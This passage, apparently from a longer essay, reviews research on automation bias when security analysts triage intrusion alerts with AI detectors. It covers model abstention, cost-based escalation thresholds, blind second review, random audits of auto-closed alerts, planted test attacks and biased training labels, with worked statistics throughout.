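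A milder version keeps the model's verdict and adds the strongest argument against it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* appears to say the meal experiment showed that this works, and describes participants as having to consider why the AI might be wrong. But none of the experiment's three forcing designs required this.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw the model's two leading answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Seeing these answers helped people on the 46 questions the model had got right but made no significant difference on the 76 it had got wrong. Splitting a question into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the model's answer, didn't produce this imbalance. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a file upload could be asked which program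 sent the files before seeing the model's verdict.

Analysts will probably also learn to skip counter-evidence when real attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, the case for theft will be wrong for the other 9,999.

Evidence is more likely to help analysts catch mistakes if it is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. This is a reason to favour source screenshots, or the investigation tool that let analysts open an alert's history with one click.

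### Letting the model abstain

A well-calibrated model can withhold its verdict on doubtful alerts and leave them to the analyst. Simulations usually assume that people then decide as they would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians, who made decisions about patients with acute breathing failure from written descriptions.

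Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI scored each condition separately. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other, the software replaced every wrong score (and a few right ones) with a message that the model "defers to you". Both groups had first treated three patients without AI. These are the results for the conditions on which the software would withhold its score:

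| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. For a SOC, that would mean fewer false alarms but just as many missed attacks. The clinicians had confirmed that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign that the patient didn't. An analyst could easily take "undetermined" as a sign that there is no attack.

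The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. A real detector could use only its confidence scores to decide, so analysts would still see the mistakes it made with high confidence. But clinicians who saw scores for two conditions may have paid less attention to the third, whose score was withheld. An intrusion alert usually gets only one verdict, so withholding it might not cause the same problem for analysts.

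Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people personal finance decisions to make. The AI withheld advice from some participants on two early decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who rated themselves as experts accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% if it hadn't. Everyone else accepted it 68% of the time if the AI had abstained and 73% if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

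All the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If senior analysts became equally receptive to a detector, they might also accept more of its wrong verdicts.

### The trust-signal proposal

The abstaining model uses confidence to decide when to withhold a verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* instead proposes a display that ties confidence to the cost of each mistake. The analyst would see a calibrated probability of attack, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation to escalate whenever the probability exceeds

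t* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The paper compares this rule with two others on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network records, using two standard classifiers.

| Escalate when | Missed attacks, logistic regression | False alarms | Missed attacks, random forest | False alarms |
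|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability is at least 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The study simulated analysts' responses instead of showing analysts these displays. The simulation assumes that people shown a raw score escalate only when it is above 70%, and that people shown the new display always follow its recommendation. The results therefore show that a lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, but they provide no evidence about how people respond to the display.

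The paper describes a planned study with 40 participants, 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but has no human results. Some sentences read as though recruitment had already happened, but elsewhere the paper describes the study as future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

The proposal also includes a safety rule that would escalate any alert with high uncertainty, even if its probability is below the threshold. The paper defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%. With a threshold of 9%, the system already escalates all of those alerts, so the rule never changes a decision.

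The cost ratio matters more. With the earlier costs of $10 and $100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the display would recommend escalating a very large share of the queue. Stating the costs openly is still a good idea, because any threshold implies a judgment about them. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues wanted language models to "tend more towards false positives" for the same reason.

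### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

They compared the tree with ordinary AI advice by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. None of the tasks involved intrusion detection, and nobody tried the tree live. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than ordinary AI advice, and it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

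When the AI was wrong, though, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People tended to get these cases wrong too, so the tie-breaker often favored the AI's wrong answer. The overall gain came from cases where the AI was right, much as in the drone experiment.

The tree also ends the matter as soon as the first analyst and the model agree that an attack is harmless. A SOC can use independent reviewers differently, by letting any one of them escalate. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 54% of the attacks labelled harmless when they saw the verdicts and 83% when they didn't. If two analysts each caught 83% and made their mistakes independently, the possible rules would work out as follows:

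| Rule for attacks the model calls harmless | Share caught |
|---|---|
| One analyst, who sees the verdict | 54% |
| Two analysts who don't see it, and both must flag the attack | 0.83² = 69% |
| One analyst who doesn't see it | 83% |
| Two analysts who don't see it, and either can flag the attack | 1 − 0.17² = 97% |

The 97% is optimistic because analysts with the same training tend to miss the same attacks. That rule also doubles the work and adds together both analysts' false alarms. Most of the improvement over 54% comes from hiding the verdict, which needs no extra staff. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the reviewer could reject alarms but not raise them, so a second such reviewer would catch none of these attacks.

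### Checking a random sample of closed alerts

None of this helps with alerts that the software closes before anyone sees them. A SOC can check those for mistakes by reviewing a random sample.

Suppose the software auto-closes 10,000 alerts a day, of which five are real attacks. If analysts review 500 at random, each attack has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

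1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The audit therefore contains no attack on about three days in four. If analysts recognise 80% of the attacks they review, the chance of finding at least one on a given day falls to about 18%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one attack each day, the audit would have to sample about 4,500 alerts, nearly half of those the software closed.

Finding no attacks in a sample of 500 alerts is weak reassurance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 attacks among the day's 10,000 alerts. Thirty such days in a row would lower that limit to about two attacks a day, assuming that the reviewers would have recognised an attack and that the rate stayed the same.

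At $10 a review, the audit costs $5,000 a day. It includes an attack every four days on average, so it costs about $20,000 per attack reviewed. That could be worth paying to prevent a $100,000 loss if the reviewer finds the attack while it is still in progress. The audit also provides an estimate of how many attacks the software closes. A SOC can improve its odds of finding an attack by sampling more heavily from important machines, as long as it reviews some alerts of every kind and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

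### Planting test attacks

Because real attacks are rare, a SOC may also plant test attacks and count how many the system catches. The SOC already knows which events are the planted attacks, so the count doesn't depend on whether a reviewer judged them correctly.

Catching all 20 of 20 planted attacks is compatible with missing up to about one attack in seven. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − m)²⁰, which is still 5% when m is about 14%. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5%, the system would have to catch 59 out of 59, and to bring it down to 1%, 299 out of 299.

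Even these figures apply only to attacks like the planted ones. A SOC can plant only what its testers have thought of, and they will often use well-known tools that the detector's developers also know. Twenty attacks may be four techniques with different addresses, which is much weaker evidence than 20 independent tests. Replayed traffic can have odd timing or lack the weeks of quiet preparation that came before a real theft. A real intruder can also study the company's backup schedule and copy it. If analysts know a test is under way, they will probably look harder than usual.

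Random audits and planted attacks work best together. An audit can catch any kind of real attack among the closed alerts but finds very few, while planted attacks give quick results about a narrower set of threats.

### Why analysts' closures can be poor training labels

Like AACT, triage software commonly learns from analysts' earlier decisions, as Wei and colleagues note. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts' feedback is used to filter later alerts and tune detectors. If analysts saw the model's verdict before they decided, some of that feedback comes from the model itself.

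If a model flags 900 of 1,000 attacks and calls the other 100 harmless, then at the rates in Microsoft's trial, analysts who see its verdicts would close 46 of those 100 as harmless, compared with 17 for analysts who don't. Those 46 attacks then enter the training data labelled harmless, and the next version of the model learns to repeat the mistake.

The same closures make the model's recall look higher than it is. The analysts confirm about 792 of the 900 attacks the model flagged and catch 54 of the 100 it missed, so the SOC's records contain about 846 attacks, of which the model flagged 94%. Its true recall is 90%. If analysts accepted every "harmless" verdict, the records would show a recall of 100%.

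Blind re-review helps analysts catch the model's mistakes. A different analyst investigates a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the model's verdict, its explanation, the alert's rank or the first analyst's decision. If the second analyst escalates many alerts that the first one closed, somebody investigates further to find out who was right. The SOC can then retrain the model on the corrected labels. It should also record whether the analyst could see the model's verdict when assigning each label, so that developers can give more weight to labels assigned without it.

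Blind reviewers can still share a misconception. If everyone at the university SOC believes Cloudflare tunnels are harmless, a second analyst will close the alert for the same reason as the first. Confirmation from outside the SOC, such as a student saying the tunnel is theirs, is better than another analyst's opinion.

### How a SOC could measure the effect

Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing senior and junior analysts with and without a language model, under time pressure, while varying what the model shows them. A SOC could run a smaller version on its own alerts:

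1. Collect alerts whose true causes people have established without the model's help, including past incidents, planted attacks and confirmed harmless events. Make sure that the set contains plenty of attacks the model calls harmless.
2. Record the model's verdict on every alert.
3. Assign analysts at random to work with or without the verdicts, and show no analyst the same alert twice. (The planned trust-signal study would show everyone the same alerts three times, so people might remember some of them.)
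4. Log each decision, the time it took and which evidence the analyst opened.
5. Compare the model alone, the analyst alone and the two together, separately for attacks and harmless alerts and for right and wrong verdicts.

The last step matters most. Here are some invented results for attacks, assuming that the model's recall is 90%:

| | Attacks the model flagged | Attacks it called harmless | All attacks |
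|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Analyst alone | 85% | 80% | 84.5% |
| Both together | 95% | 55% | 91% |

The combination has the best result in the final column, but analysts who see the verdicts miss 45% of the attacks that the model called harmless, while analysts working alone miss only 20% of them. If the SOC could keep the 95% in the first column and return to 80% in the second, it would catch 93.5% of all attacks. Hiding only the "harmless" verdicts wouldn't achieve this, because analysts would soon learn what a missing verdict meant. Asking analysts for a first judgement on every alert before showing the verdict might work, and the SOC could test that as a fourth arrangement.

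A test with few wrong verdicts can detect only large differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Microsoft's (46% against 17%), each group needs about 36 independent judgements of attacks that the model called harmless. Ten analysts per group judging four such attacks each would be barely enough, because several judgements from one person provide somewhat less information than the same number from different people. Detecting an improvement from 46% to 36% would take about 375 judgements per group, which is more than most SOCs could collect alone, so several would have to pool their results. They would also have to repeat the test when the model changes, since a new version may make different mistakes.
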